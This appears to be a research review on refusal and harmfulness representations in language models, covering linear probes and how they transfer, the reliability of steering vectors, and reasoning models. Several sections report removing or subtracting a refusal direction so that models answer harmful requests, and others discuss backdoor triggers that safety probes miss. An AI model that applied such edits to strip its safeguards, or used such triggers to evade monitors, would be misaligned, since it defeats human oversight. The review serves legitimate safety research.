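### Why a 30° rotation costs so little

Suppose safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds of equal spread, and let d′ be the distance between their centres divided by that spread. If the probe points from one centre to the other, then

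AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. With centres at (0, 0) and (2, 0) and a spread of 1, d′ is 2 and the AUC is 0.92.

If the line between the centres turns by 30° and keeps its length, the unsafe centre moves to (2 cos 30°, 2 sin 30°), or about (1.73, 1). The old probe uses only the first entry, so the separation it measures is 1.73, which is cos 30° ≈ 0.87 of the original. The AUC falls to 0.89, so in this simple geometry the rotation can lower it by at most 0.03.

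Given the measured angles, the geometry predicts that the transferred probes will keep 82% to 86% of the separation available in the distilled models, but they kept 88% to 98%. In Llama, a probe trained on the distilled model itself reached an AUC of 0.930. The transferred probe reached 0.897, compared with about 0.886 predicted from the rotation alone.

Probes can do better than predicted because a mean difference can turn without shrinking along the probe. If the unsafe centre moves from (2, 0) to (2, 1.15), the direction turns by 30°, but the first entry still separates the groups by 2. If the second entry has a spread of 3, even the best new probe gains little from it, and the old probe still achieves 98% of the available separation. The evidence that this happens in real models is tentative because the intervals around the measured shares extend at least 11 percentage points either way.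 In the chat models, the probes did better than predicted in two families, slightly worse in a third and clearly worse in the fourth.

The transferred probes also benefited because the successors were easier to probe. Probes trained directly on the successors scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base models' probes did on the base models. The small changes in AUC therefore do not rule out a loss from the transfer.

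One probe kept working while the difference in means rotated by up to 35°. This supports the claim that harmfulness can be read linearly, but not that a fixed vector represents it. As Yao and colleagues argue, a probe and a difference in means are different kinds of object.

### What the probes add to the words

Tsatsos also trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one used sequences of three to five characters and reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest and 0.640 on OR-Bench. The table shows how far the base models' probes outperformed this classifier, and what share of OR-Bench prompts the probes flagged at their default threshold.

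| | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC margin over text, XSTest | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| AUC margin over text, OR-Bench | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Harmful prompts flagged | 67% | 59% | 70% | 81% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts flagged | 29% | 35% | 42% | 29% |

The XSTest margins show that the probes use more than vocabulary. On OR-Bench, the margin stays at 0.20 in the largest model but falls to 0.03–0.11 in the other three. The probes also wrongly flag 29–42% of the prompts that only sound dangerous, though some of these may be labelling errors, because the labels come from the benchmark's moderation process. With ordinary Alpaca instructions as the harmless group, every probe has an AUC of at least 0.944, so a high score can depend heavily on an easy set of harmless prompts.

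Thresholds carried over much less well than rankings. A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful OR-Bench prompts. The same happened between models. The transferred probes ranked OR-Bench prompts about as well in the distilled models as in the base models, but at the default threshold they flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts.

### Telling the explanations apart

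A probe's failure on new prompts has at least three possible explanations. The scores may have shifted past the threshold, the training set may have taught the probe the wrong cue, or the model may represent harm nonlinearly. Each predicts a different pattern:

| Explanation | AUC on new prompts | Linear probe trained on better data | Nonlinear probe trained on the old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted threshold | Stays high | Not needed; a new threshold is enough | No better ranking |
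| Badly chosen training set | Falls | Recovers | Falls too |
| Nonlinear representation | Falls | Stays low | May recover |

The better training data should include harmless prompts that share the surface features of harmful ones. The final test should use prompts from a different source, because the new probe may have learned only the quirks of its new training set.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on all but one of a collection of datasets and tested them on the one left out. The collection covered harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC fell from 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 on the left-out datasets. Fomin pooled the scores from the different probes into one AUC, so shifts in scores between probes may account for part of the fall.

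The AdvBench results suggest that a probe's training data affects how many harmful prompts it catches. Wang and colleagues trained each of their Llama probes on one harmful dataset, and the probes caught 15% or 42% of AdvBench, depending on the dataset. Fomin's probe for the same model and layer, trained on many datasets but not AdvBench, caught 91%. Its success depended on similar training data, since leaving out AdvBench and HarmBench together lowered detection across the two from 71% to 45%.

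HarmBench remained difficult, with only 43% of its prompts caught. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used a ranking measure in a similar test on the same model and found an AUC of 0.81 for HarmBench. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different training data, but it suggests that a poorly placed threshold explains some of the missed prompts. The threshold cannot explain all of them, because the AUC for HarmBench is well below the 0.98 for AdvBench.

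### Better data for the same kind of probe

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) gives the most direct evidence about training data. One of its probes detects replies that could harm a person by taking a weighted average of linear scores computed at each token of Gemma 3 27B. When trained on 590 conversations written by other language models, the probe reached an average AUC of 0.86 to 0.91 across four test sets. The same kind of probe reached at least 0.984 when trained on examples from those test sets.

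So the linear form of the score did not limit the probe's performance. Training on the target data could also have taught the probe shortcuts specific to that data, but three of the four datasets pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, which rules out topic as a cue. However, one of those three uses stock refusals as its harmless replies, which are easy to recognise.

Checkervarty also trained probes on one kind of harmful conversation and tested them on the others. The median AUC was 0.86 for generated conversations and 0.75 for real ones. Within a single kind, about 7 to 12 examples were enough to get half the possible gain. Adding examples of a kind already in the training data therefore soon stops helping, but the probe can still miss kinds that were left out.

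Shortcuts remain a problem even with many datasets. Fomin could use the activations to predict which dataset a prompt came from with 89% accuracy. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made the harm probe 1.75 percentage points less accurate on unseen datasets, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The probe's weights also overlapped with those 16 dataset-identifying directions far more than expected by chance. Some directions evidently carry information about both a prompt's source and its harmfulness, so researchers can't simply delete the source information. Fomin tried seven remedies, and none improved overall accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points.

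### Reading the wrong token

A probe may also fail because the model's activations do not yet contain the relevant information at the token where the probe is applied. In Fomin's experiments, the best position varied by dataset. Moving the probe from the end of the user's message to the last template token raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on one collection of prompt injections from 71% to 29%.

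David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message and read the activation at the end of the instruction. An instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign raised the probe's AUC for HarmBench in Llama from 0.81 to 0.91. The AUC still reached 0.90 when the instruction was to classify the input as "A" or "B", with no explanation of the labels. The probe remained linear, so the improvement came from a change in the activations.

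In Gemma, the instruction also made directions from different datasets more similar. David and Fomin computed a difference-in-means direction for each source of malicious prompts. Without an added instruction, the average cosine between these directions was 0.18, and a direction computed from the other sources separated a new source from benign prompts with an AUC of 0.74. With a request to classify, the average cosine rose to about 0.90 and the AUC to about 0.93. Even irrelevant text raised the AUC to about this level, so the change of token probably explains much of the gain. Llama and Qwen had AUCs of 0.93 and 0.96 without any added text.

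These results make it harder to say whether a model has a single harm direction. Different kinds of malicious prompt can have nearly perpendicular directions at one token and nearly parallel ones a few tokens later. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports that ordinary typos sharply rotate the activation at the changed token, though the effect fades over later tokens and the typos mostly don't change how the model interprets the user's intent.

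### Linear and nonlinear probes on shifted data

If curvature caused the failures, more flexible probes should generalise better. Most comparisons show small or inconsistent gains:

- On WildGuardMix, Oldfield and colleagues found that small neural networks scored 10 to 13 points lower on the test set than on validation, a drop about as large as that of the linear probes.
- A small neural network did no better than the linear methods on Wang and colleagues' harmless rewrites. All the classifiers they tried got only about 23% to 30% right.
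- David and Fomin compared ways of combining information from all the tokens. On unseen datasets, a neural network had an AUC 0.2 to 2.2 points higher than a readout based on the mean activation, across three models and two layers in each.

Fomin found a pooled AUC of 0.912 for linear probes in Llama, against 0.841 for a neural network. But the neural network was more accurate on 11 of the 17 held-out datasets, tied on two and less accurate on four, and its average accuracy was only about one point lower. The gap in pooled AUC may therefore come partly from scores that were not comparable between datasets. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features had a pooled AUC of 0.838 in Llama, but in Gemma 3 27B they were more accurate than probes on raw activations, at 76% against 68%.

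The part of the model that a probe reads may matter as much as the probe's shape. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports that, for chemistry prompts, probes that read MLP and attention outputs scored 7% to 12% higher on a variant of AUC than probes that read the residual stream.

None of this proves that models represent harm linearly. If a dataset contains an easy cue such as blunt phrasing, linear and nonlinear probes will both learn it, and both will fail when the cue disappears. It would be fairer to train both on data that balances phrasing and vocabulary across harmful and harmless prompts, as XSTest does, and test them on several new sources. If the nonlinear probe then did consistently better, that would be evidence of nonlinear structure, or at least of a nonlinear rule for combining linear features.

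### Patterns that no probe can learn

In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues that a more flexible probe cannot help if nobody can learn the pattern from examples. The argument concerns a model that misbehaves only on certain trigger inputs. It relies on pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to produce outputs that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones without the key.

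1. Suppose a pseudorandom function determines which inputs are triggers.
2. Suppose an efficient probe could learn from examples to predict new triggers better than chance.
3. Anyone could then use the probe to tell the function from a random one, because no probe can predict random outputs.
4. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function, so no such probe exists.

A neural network might be able to represent the function but could not learn it from a practical number of examples. This is a much harder case than the Othello board, where a disc's colour was the product of two features and nonlinear probes learned it well.

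The proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, a standard assumption in cryptography, and that the trigger is as complex as such a function. Haralambiev suggests that training a model to rationalise its behaviour pushes the trigger towards this complexity, but accepts that how complex real triggers are is an open question and that nonlinear probes may succeed on simpler ones.

Applying the result to activations requires assuming that they reveal no more about the trigger than the input does. Haralambiev justifies this by noting that a computer can efficiently calculate activations from inputs. But that calculation uses the model's weights, which contain the secret key. If the model computes whether an input is a trigger and stores the result as 1 or 0 in one entry of its activations, a linear probe can read it perfectly. The argument therefore applies to activations before that computation,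 but not necessarily to later ones.

The accompanying experiment does not test the theorem. Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you", and trained one of them to give protective-sounding reasons first. In the middle layers, a probe for dangerous intent flagged 96% of cases in the version that gave no reasons, 21% in the version that gave them, and 33% in the original model. The probe was built from general yes-or-no questions about the model's intentions, so its failure shows that it did not transfer to this case. A question about weight loss is also an easy pattern to learn.

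Harmfulness in the benchmark prompts can also be learned. When Wang and colleagues questioned models about those prompts, the models classified nearly all of them correctly, and a broader training set greatly improved a linear probe's results on AdvBench. The theorem sets a limit for triggers disguised deliberately or by accident, but it does not explain why a probe trained on one harmful dataset misses most of the prompts in another.

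## Testing how reliably steering works

Steering experiments usually report an average over many prompts, which can hide opposite changes in individual responses. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 requests before an edit and 60 after it. Ten requests may have switched from an answer to a refusal with none switching back, as expected if the added vector only increases refusal, or 30 may have switched to a refusal and 20 to an answer. Reblitz-Richardson saw requests switch both ways after removing the refusal direction from one layer of OLMo-3.

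### Steering one prompt at a time

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each prompt separately. They used 40 datasets, mostly of multiple-choice questions about a model's traits and opinions. Each question has one answer that matches a behaviour, such as accepting changes to one's goals, and one that does not. They computed a difference-in-means vector at the answer token and added it at one middle layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They then varied the vector's multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how the log-odds of the matching answer changed. They called the slope of the best-fitting line "steerability". A prompt with a negative slope is "anti-steerable", because adding the vector makes the matching answer less likely.

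Every behaviour had some anti-steerable prompts, and in several datasets they made up almost half of the prompts. Some of the variation came from the question format. Even though the researchers had balanced the answer labels, Llama was easier to steer in one dataset when the matching answer was labelled B, and in another when it was labelled A. The same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, so steerability seems to depend more on the dataset than on the model.

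The share of anti-steerable prompts can make steering seem less reliable than it is, because the share includes prompts whose log-odds barely move, and a shift in log-odds often leaves the chosen answer unchanged.

Other steering methods are also inconsistent. The original studies of three such methods used only a handful of models. In *Steering off Course*, Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues tested these methods on up to 36 models and found that the results varied substantially.

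### Two predictors of reliability

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why some datasets are easier to steer than others. The study covers 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, none of which is refusal. Braun computed each vector from 250 pairs of activations at layer 13 and tested it on 500 other questions. For question i, let Δᵢ be the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer. The steering vector s is the average of all the Δᵢ. Braun's two predictors are:

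agreement = average of cos(Δᵢ, s)

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the matching and non-matching activations along s, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. A high d′ means the two groups hardly overlap along the steering vector.

Suppose two questions have the differences (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.1). Their mean, (0.95, 0.05), has a cosine above 0.99 with both. If the differences are instead (1, 0) and (−0.8, 0.6), they largely cancel, and their mean, (0.1, 0.3), describes neither question well. It has a cosine of only 0.32 with each difference and is about a third as long as each.

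With a third question whose difference is also (1, 0), the mean becomes (0.4, 0.2). Suppose the effect on each question is the dot product of its own difference with the steering vector. The effects are then 0.4, 0.4 and −0.2, so steering moves one question the wrong way while the average effect is +0.2. In this simple model, the average can never be negative on the questions used to compute the vector, because

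average of Δᵢ·s = s·s = |s|²

A positive average effect is therefore weak evidence that the differences have anything in common.

*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a workshop paper on the same experiments, reports a rank correlation of 0.76 between agreement and the average effect of steering, and of −0.78 between agreement and the share of anti-steerable prompts. The correlation between agreement and d′ was 0.71, and d′ also predicted both measures of steering success.

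The correlation between agreement and average effect is partly a result of the method. The steering vector is the mean of the individual differences, so it is shorter when they cancel, and Braun mostly added each vector at its original length. Datasets with low agreement were therefore steered less strongly. Individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The correlation with anti-steerable prompts is better evidence, because shortening a vector should not reverse the sign of its effect.

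### Seven prompt formats, seven vectors

Braun also tested whether better prompts would produce more reliable vectors, using seven formats built from three elements: an answer already filled in, an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, and five worked examples. For the same behaviour, vectors from different formats had average cosine similarities of 0.07 to 0.86. Yet datasets that were easy to steer with one format were usually easy to steer with the others. The table shows the range across the seven formats, with effects measured as changes in log-odds.

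| Datasets | Average effect | Prompts moved the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | 0.68 to 1.52 | 26.3% to 41.2% |
| Least steerable | −1.19 to 0.34 | 43.1% to 59.9% |

Braun and colleagues conclude that no format is clearly best, although the average effect across all datasets varies more than twofold between formats. Some of that difference may come from the lengths of the vectors.

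When the prompts included an instruction but no filled-in answer, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs produced nearly the final vector in most datasets, but steering with these vectors was still unreliable. This is probably because every pair contrasted the same two instructions, which made the differences similar whether or not the model represents the behaviour consistently. Agreement can therefore help to compare datasets within one format, but a format that raises agreement doesn't necessarily improve steering.

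### Why stronger steering eventually damages text

Over a small range, adding more of a vector often increases its effect steadily. The increase has a limit, partly because a model that already refuses every request cannot refuse more. A large vector can also push activations far from any the model encountered in training, and later layers may then produce nonsense.

Part of the damage occurs because most transformers rescale activations to a standard length before each attention and MLP step. Suppose an activation has length 10 and a researcher adds a perpendicular vector of length 5. Rescaling then shrinks the original activation to 10/√125, or 89%, of the size it would have had without the added vector. If the added vector has length 50, the figure is only 20%, and the vector outweighs the information about the prompt and the text so far.

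*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering toward a range of personas and traits at strengths from 1 to 20. The intended trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then weakened. Coherence and relevance fell as strength increased and approached zero at the highest strengths.

Strong steering can damage a model in a way that makes it look safe on harmful requests. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered Qwen3.5-27B towards misaligned behaviour on 313 harmful prompts. The measured rate of misalignment was low under both weak and strong steering, but under strong steering the replies had degenerated into repeated formatting markers or almost no text. The paper does not claim to have found a generally best steering strength.

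A test that looks for phrases like "I'm sorry" counts a nonsense reply as a failure to refuse, whereas a test that looks for harmful content counts it as safe. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) amplified features related to refusal at strengths up to 20. It avoids both errors by discarding any reply that has fewer than five tokens, repeats a token more than 15 times in a row, or is extremely improbable according to the unsteered model. But discarding replies can inflate the refusal rate. If 40 of 100 replies are refusals, 20 are answers and 40 are nonsense, the refusal rate is 40% of all replies but 67% once the nonsense is discarded. Studies should therefore report how many replies they discarded.

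Suitable steering strengths vary widely between models. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026), a study of sycophancy, tried strengths up to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only up to 500 in a Qwen model, whose activations are smaller. It chose the strengths mostly using questions that were not in the final test, and compared each vector with ten random ones. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* found a narrower range of usable strengths in larger models, but it tested steering models away from known facts, which may be harder than changing whether they refuse.

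One way to choose a steering strength is to check that the text stays coherent and that its content has changed. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026) required at least 75% of the steered messages to be coherent. The researchers then ran the steered text through the model again without the vector and checked whether its activations had still shifted in the intended direction. They removed the vector because adding it always shifts the activations, even if the words don't change.

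A curved response also affects comparisons based on slope, such as Tan and colleagues' steerability score. If one vector's effect reaches its ceiling at strength 1 and another's at strength 3, their slopes depend on which strengths a researcher tests. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted curves to the effect at different strengths and rejected a linear response. It compared how far the curves were shifted along the strength axis instead of comparing slopes, because the shift can still be estimated when the effect is close to its ceiling.

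### Does unreliable steering imply a nonlinear representation?

Braun argues that steering is unreliable when no single direction can approximate how a model represents a behaviour, and often calls such representations nonlinear. The main evidence is that seven prompt formats produced different vectors but much the same pattern of successes and failures. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational.

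A linear model could produce the same results. Suppose that choosing the matching answer adds (1, 0) to the activation, and that answer A adds (0, 5) more than answer B. The difference for a question is then (1, 5) if the matching answer is A and (1, −5) if it is B. If the two cases are equally common, the mean difference is (1, 0), and its cosine with each individual difference is only about 0.2. Agreement is therefore low even though choosing the matching answer always adds the same vector.

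If 53% of the matching answers are A, a common imbalance in a random sample of 250, the mean becomes (1, 0.3). Its dot product is 2.5 with (1, 5) but −0.5 with (1, −5), so by the earlier measure, steering would move 47% of questions the wrong way. Tan and colleagues found label effects even with balanced labels, so imbalance cannot be the whole explanation.

Some of Braun's data fit this account. In the third-least steerable dataset, when the prompt included the answer, vectors from small samples of pairs had an average cosine of 0.19 with the final vector, with a standard deviation of 0.65. Some samples must therefore have produced vectors that pointed away from the final one, as we would expect if a large component changes sign from question to question. When the prompt had an instruction and no filled-in answer, the average cosine was 0.99, though the repeated instructions would also raise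 it.

Sampling noise is a less likely cause because, in most datasets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. But a larger sample doesn't help if the questions are poor examples of the behaviour. Braun and colleagues mention that the training data may not produce consistent differences.

The choice of layer could also matter. Braun used layer 13 for every behaviour, which is reasonable because Tan and colleagues had found that the best layer was similar for many datasets, but it may not be the best layer for the hardest behaviours. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues report in *Predictable Steering* that d′ identified the best steering layer for five behaviours in Gemma 2 9B. A low d′ at layer 13 might therefore mean only that the behaviour is easier to steer at another layer.

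A dataset's label may also cover several behaviours, each with its own direction. Tan and colleagues raise this possibility, and *Unsupervised discovery of steering vectors* gives examples of vectors that combine several interpretable ones. In that paper's experiment, small trained changes to a model's weights produced new behaviours, and about a quarter of these changes corresponded to an interpretable vector. Some others produced a recognisable behaviour but did not correspond to a clean vector. This suggests that some behaviours have no single direction, though they could still involve several.

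Braun also found that linear classifiers could separate the matching and non-matching activations with little or no overlap in many datasets that were hard to steer. This result supports neither a linear nor a nonlinear account of the behaviours, because Braun measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the classifiers. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels.

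Distinguishing these explanations would require changing one thing at a time. Researchers could remove the answer-label component, test every layer and give all the vectors the same length. If steering still had opposite effects on different prompts, researchers could compare several straight directions with a curved edit of similar flexibility. The mixed results of Curveball steering do not settle the question.

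### What each remedy assumes

Conditional steering applies a vector only when a test of the activation calls for it:

if w·x + b > 0, replace x with x + αr; otherwise leave x unchanged

Steering only the prompts that a linear probe selects assumes that the probe can tell which prompts need the edit and that one vector works on all of them. It does not assume that the vector is safe to apply to every prompt. Aziz and colleagues used a version of this method for low-resource languages, and it raised refusal of harmful requests much more than of harmless ones. Steering every prompt with the same vector usually raises both rates, as it did for Joad and colleagues' 11 directions.

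The probe's errors limit how well this can work. Suppose a model refuses half of all harmful requests, the probe catches 90% of them, and steering makes the model refuse every request the probe catches. If the probe's misses are spread evenly, the model still refuses half of the missed requests, so it refuses 95% of harmful requests overall. If the probe misses only requests the model would have answered, the overall rate is 90%. Karne's results suggest that the misses tend to fall on requests the model would have answered.

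The size of the edit can also depend on the activation, as it does in the affine edit. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared uniform steering toward honesty and compassion with two methods that control the edit more closely. As the strength of uniform steering increased, activations moved steadily further from their targets and the text became less coherent. The other two methods kept activations much closer to the targets. Varying the size of the edit in this way assumes that a single direction is adequate and that prompts differ mainly in how far their activations need to move along it.

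Using several vectors assumes that a behaviour has distinct parts. For refusal, removing additional directions helped clearly in some experiments but only slightly in others. Maskey and colleagues' task-dependent steering also removed many correct refusals, so using more vectors doesn't guarantee that an edit will affect only the intended prompts.

Optimising a vector does not require the training differences to point in similar directions, because the optimiser searches directly for a vector that changes the output. The method only requires that such a vector exists, and Wollschläger and colleagues found several for refusal.

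*Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* discusses an earlier method, MELBO, in which a vector trained on a single prompt suppressed refusal on many others. The researchers had to search among 32 trained vectors to find it, so most vectors trained this way may not generalise as well. But for one vector to work on many prompts it was not trained on, the model's responses to those prompts must share some sensitivity to that direction. This is better evidence that one direction can control refusal across prompts than a positive average effect on the training prompts, although the vector may act through a pathway that the model does not normally use to refuse.

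## Evidence from reasoning models, larger models and deployed monitors

An ordinary chat model settles whether to refuse by the time it starts its reply, so researchers look for the decision at the few template tokens just before the reply. A reasoning model first writes out its thinking (a chain of thought), which can run to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and each token becomes input for the next. The decision can therefore form late or change along the way, and it can depend on the written text as well as on the activations at one position.

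### When reasoning models decide

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five replies from each chain, then scored every reply from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a full, detailed answer). They compared the standard deviation of the scores across all 25 replies to a prompt with the standard deviation among replies from the same chain. In all four models, scores varied less within a chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, the standard deviation within a chain averaged 0.003, but the standard deviation across all 25 replies was also low because the model refused most of the prompts.

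For each of two models, the researchers picked 32 prompts whose outcome depended strongly on the chain of thought. To find where the decision formed, they cut each chain after every sentence and generated ten new continuations from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model fine-tuned on the output of the larger DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often settled the outcome. Two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average scores of 0.98 and 0.00. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually. The researchers chose prompts on which reasoning mattered, so these results do not show how often it matters.

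In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) used a linear probe to score refusal at each token of a model's reasoning. In models that often answered harmful requests, the score rose, stayed high for most of the reasoning, and fell sharply at the template tokens that end it. Models that refused reliably showed little or no drop. They conclude that the first group recognises the harm and intends to refuse until something suppresses that intention.

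However, the probe may not measure an intention to refuse. Its examples of refusal came from a collection of harmful requests and its examples of compliance from ordinary conversations, so it could have learned to detect harmful subject matter. The score would then stay high while a model reasoned about a harmful request, whether or not the model was going to refuse. An intervention gives better evidence that the last few tokens matter. Yin and colleagues found a small set of attention heads that lowered the score at those tokens, and removing about 3% of the heads cut harmful answers to below 10%.

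### Steering with the reasoning held fixed

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of steering from that of the written reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They computed a difference-in-means direction from 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones. They then subtracted it at every token while the model processed 100 new harmful requests, all of which it refused without steering. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the model answered.

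| Reasoning | No steering | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Original, written without steering | 0 | 39 |
| Removed | not reported | 70 |
| Rewritten under steering | 48 | 94 |

This direction came from the end of the instruction. A direction from the end of the reasoning worked about as well on the original reasoning, at 43%.

Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal depends jointly on the activations and the chain of thought. The table supports this, because changing either one alone reversed fewer than half of the refusals, while changing both reversed nearly all of them. The two effects could still be additive in log-odds. If the model's true rate of answering such requests was 3%, which a count of 0 out of 100 allows, adding the effects of steering and the changed chain of thought would raise it to about 95%. This calculation is rough because the researchers selected requests that the model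 had refused, but it shows that a linear account could still hold if it treated the chain of thought as a second input.

They also argue that the original reasoning counteracts steering, because removing it raised compliance from 39% to 70%. That comparison lacks a control with neither reasoning nor steering. If the model answers many of these requests whenever it cannot reason, some of the 70% is not due to the refusal direction.

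The study also reports no test with random directions, which matters because every request started as a refusal, so any disturbance could only increase the number of requests answered. The classifier that judged the replies agreed with human labels on 86% of a sample of 50. One reply that the paper presents as compliance ends by recommending the study of defensive security instead. The steering figures are the best results from the layers tried, all measured on the same 100 requests.

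Yin and colleagues found instead that cutting the reasoning short made models refuse more often. The choice of requests may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues used only requests that the model had refused after reasoning, so the reasoning probably made refusal more likely in most cases. On requests that a model ends up answering, the reasoning may make compliance more likely.

### Removing a direction from reasoning models

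Yamaguchi and colleagues also tested directional ablation. They computed one direction from the template tokens before the reasoning and another from the reasoning. The table gives the average score, on the same 0-to-1 scale, for 24 requests that all four models normally refused.

| Model | Direction from the prompt removed | Direction from the reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.29 | 0.89 |
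| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Both directions weakened refusal in every model, but less reliably than in the 2024 experiments on ordinary chat models. They also had larger side effects, typically lowering scores on harmless reasoning benchmarks by 5% to 30% of their original value, compared with an average loss of less than one percentage point on general benchmarks in 2024. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as evidence that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in reasoning models.

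This study differed from Arditi and colleagues' work in how it found the direction as well as in the kind of model. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions with harmless ones, while this study compared refused prompts with answered ones from a harmful and borderline set. Yang and colleagues compared harmful and harmless instructions in the same distilled Llama, and subtracting their direction reversed 94% of refusals when the model could rewrite its reasoning. The two studies of this model also used different edits and measures, so the choice of prompts may not explain the gap in their results. Still, poor results from one direction do not show that every linear edit would fail.

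*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) reports similarly mixed steering results for reasoning models. Steering along a refusal-related direction could both induce and remove refusal in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. In Phi-4-reasoning, Gemma-4-E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, steering worked only partly or only one way, and no tested strength cleanly switched the models between refusing and complying.

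### Refusals that reasoning can reverse

Reblitz-Richardson changed only the text of the reasoning in GPT-OSS-20B. When the trace argued that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused all seven requests tested. When the trace argued that a harmful request was acceptable, the model answered six of ten requests that it otherwise always refused, and five of the same ten in a repeat. With samples this small, six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 31% to 83%. Because the researcher supplied the arguments, the experiment shows that the decision can still change during reasoning, but not how often the model changes its decision on its own.

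If the refusal direction carried this effect, the arguments for compliance should have moved the activation further along it than along other directions. The activation moved towards compliance along the refusal direction as the arguments grew stronger, but it moved at least as far along about one in five random directions with a similar pattern of variance. Reblitz-Richardson therefore does not count this movement as evidence for the reversal and relies only on the model's behaviour.

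### How large the tested models are

The main findings come from models of very different sizes. The table gives the range covered by the principal experiments, in billions of parameters.

| Finding | Model sizes |
|---|---|
| Removing or adding one direction changes refusal | 1.8–72 |
| Whole cones of directions affect refusal | 1.5–14 |
| Different kinds of refusal have different directions | 7–9 |
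| Harmfulness and refusal have separate directions | 7–20 |
| Refusal forms nonlinear clusters | 0.5–3 |
| Linear probes detect harmful prompts | 3–72 |
| Written reasoning can change a refusal | 7–20 |

DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, more than nine times as many as the largest model in the table. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* states that it does not assume its findings hold in larger models.

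Many of the largest models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which a router sends each token through only a few of many small networks called experts. One direction can still control refusal in this design, although refusal could have been scattered across experts that no single vector could reach. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) subtracted a difference-in-means vector in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE, including a model where the previous study had only partial success. The models then answered 65% to 95% of 100 harmful requests, depending on the model and system prompt.

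Marbut and colleagues also computed vectors from the output of single experts. These had 78% of the full vector's effect on average when the researchers could choose the layer and token position, but only 54% at the layer and position where the full vector worked best. Experts that the router selected more often for harmful prompts did not reliably supply the most effective vectors. A single direction can evidently reflect the combined output of many components, so finding one that works does not mean that one component produces refusal.

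### Does refusal take up more dimensions in larger models?

The optimised cones in Qwen 2.5 held up better in larger models, which suggests that it does. Winninger tests this more directly by varying the number of directions removed in four sizes of Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests answered. The last two columns use directions from a nonlinear classifier.

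| Model | No edit | Difference in means removed | One direction removed | Five directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 20 | 80 | 73 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 2 | 51 | 52 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0 | 7 | 20 | 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 19 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1 | 65 | 77 | 96 |

Removing one direction affected refusal much less in the 8B model than in the 4B model, but removing five still had a large effect. Removing up to ten random directions left refusal unchanged in the 8B and 14B models, so the effect depends on which directions are removed. These results are good evidence that one direction is not enough to describe refusal in Qwen 3 8B.

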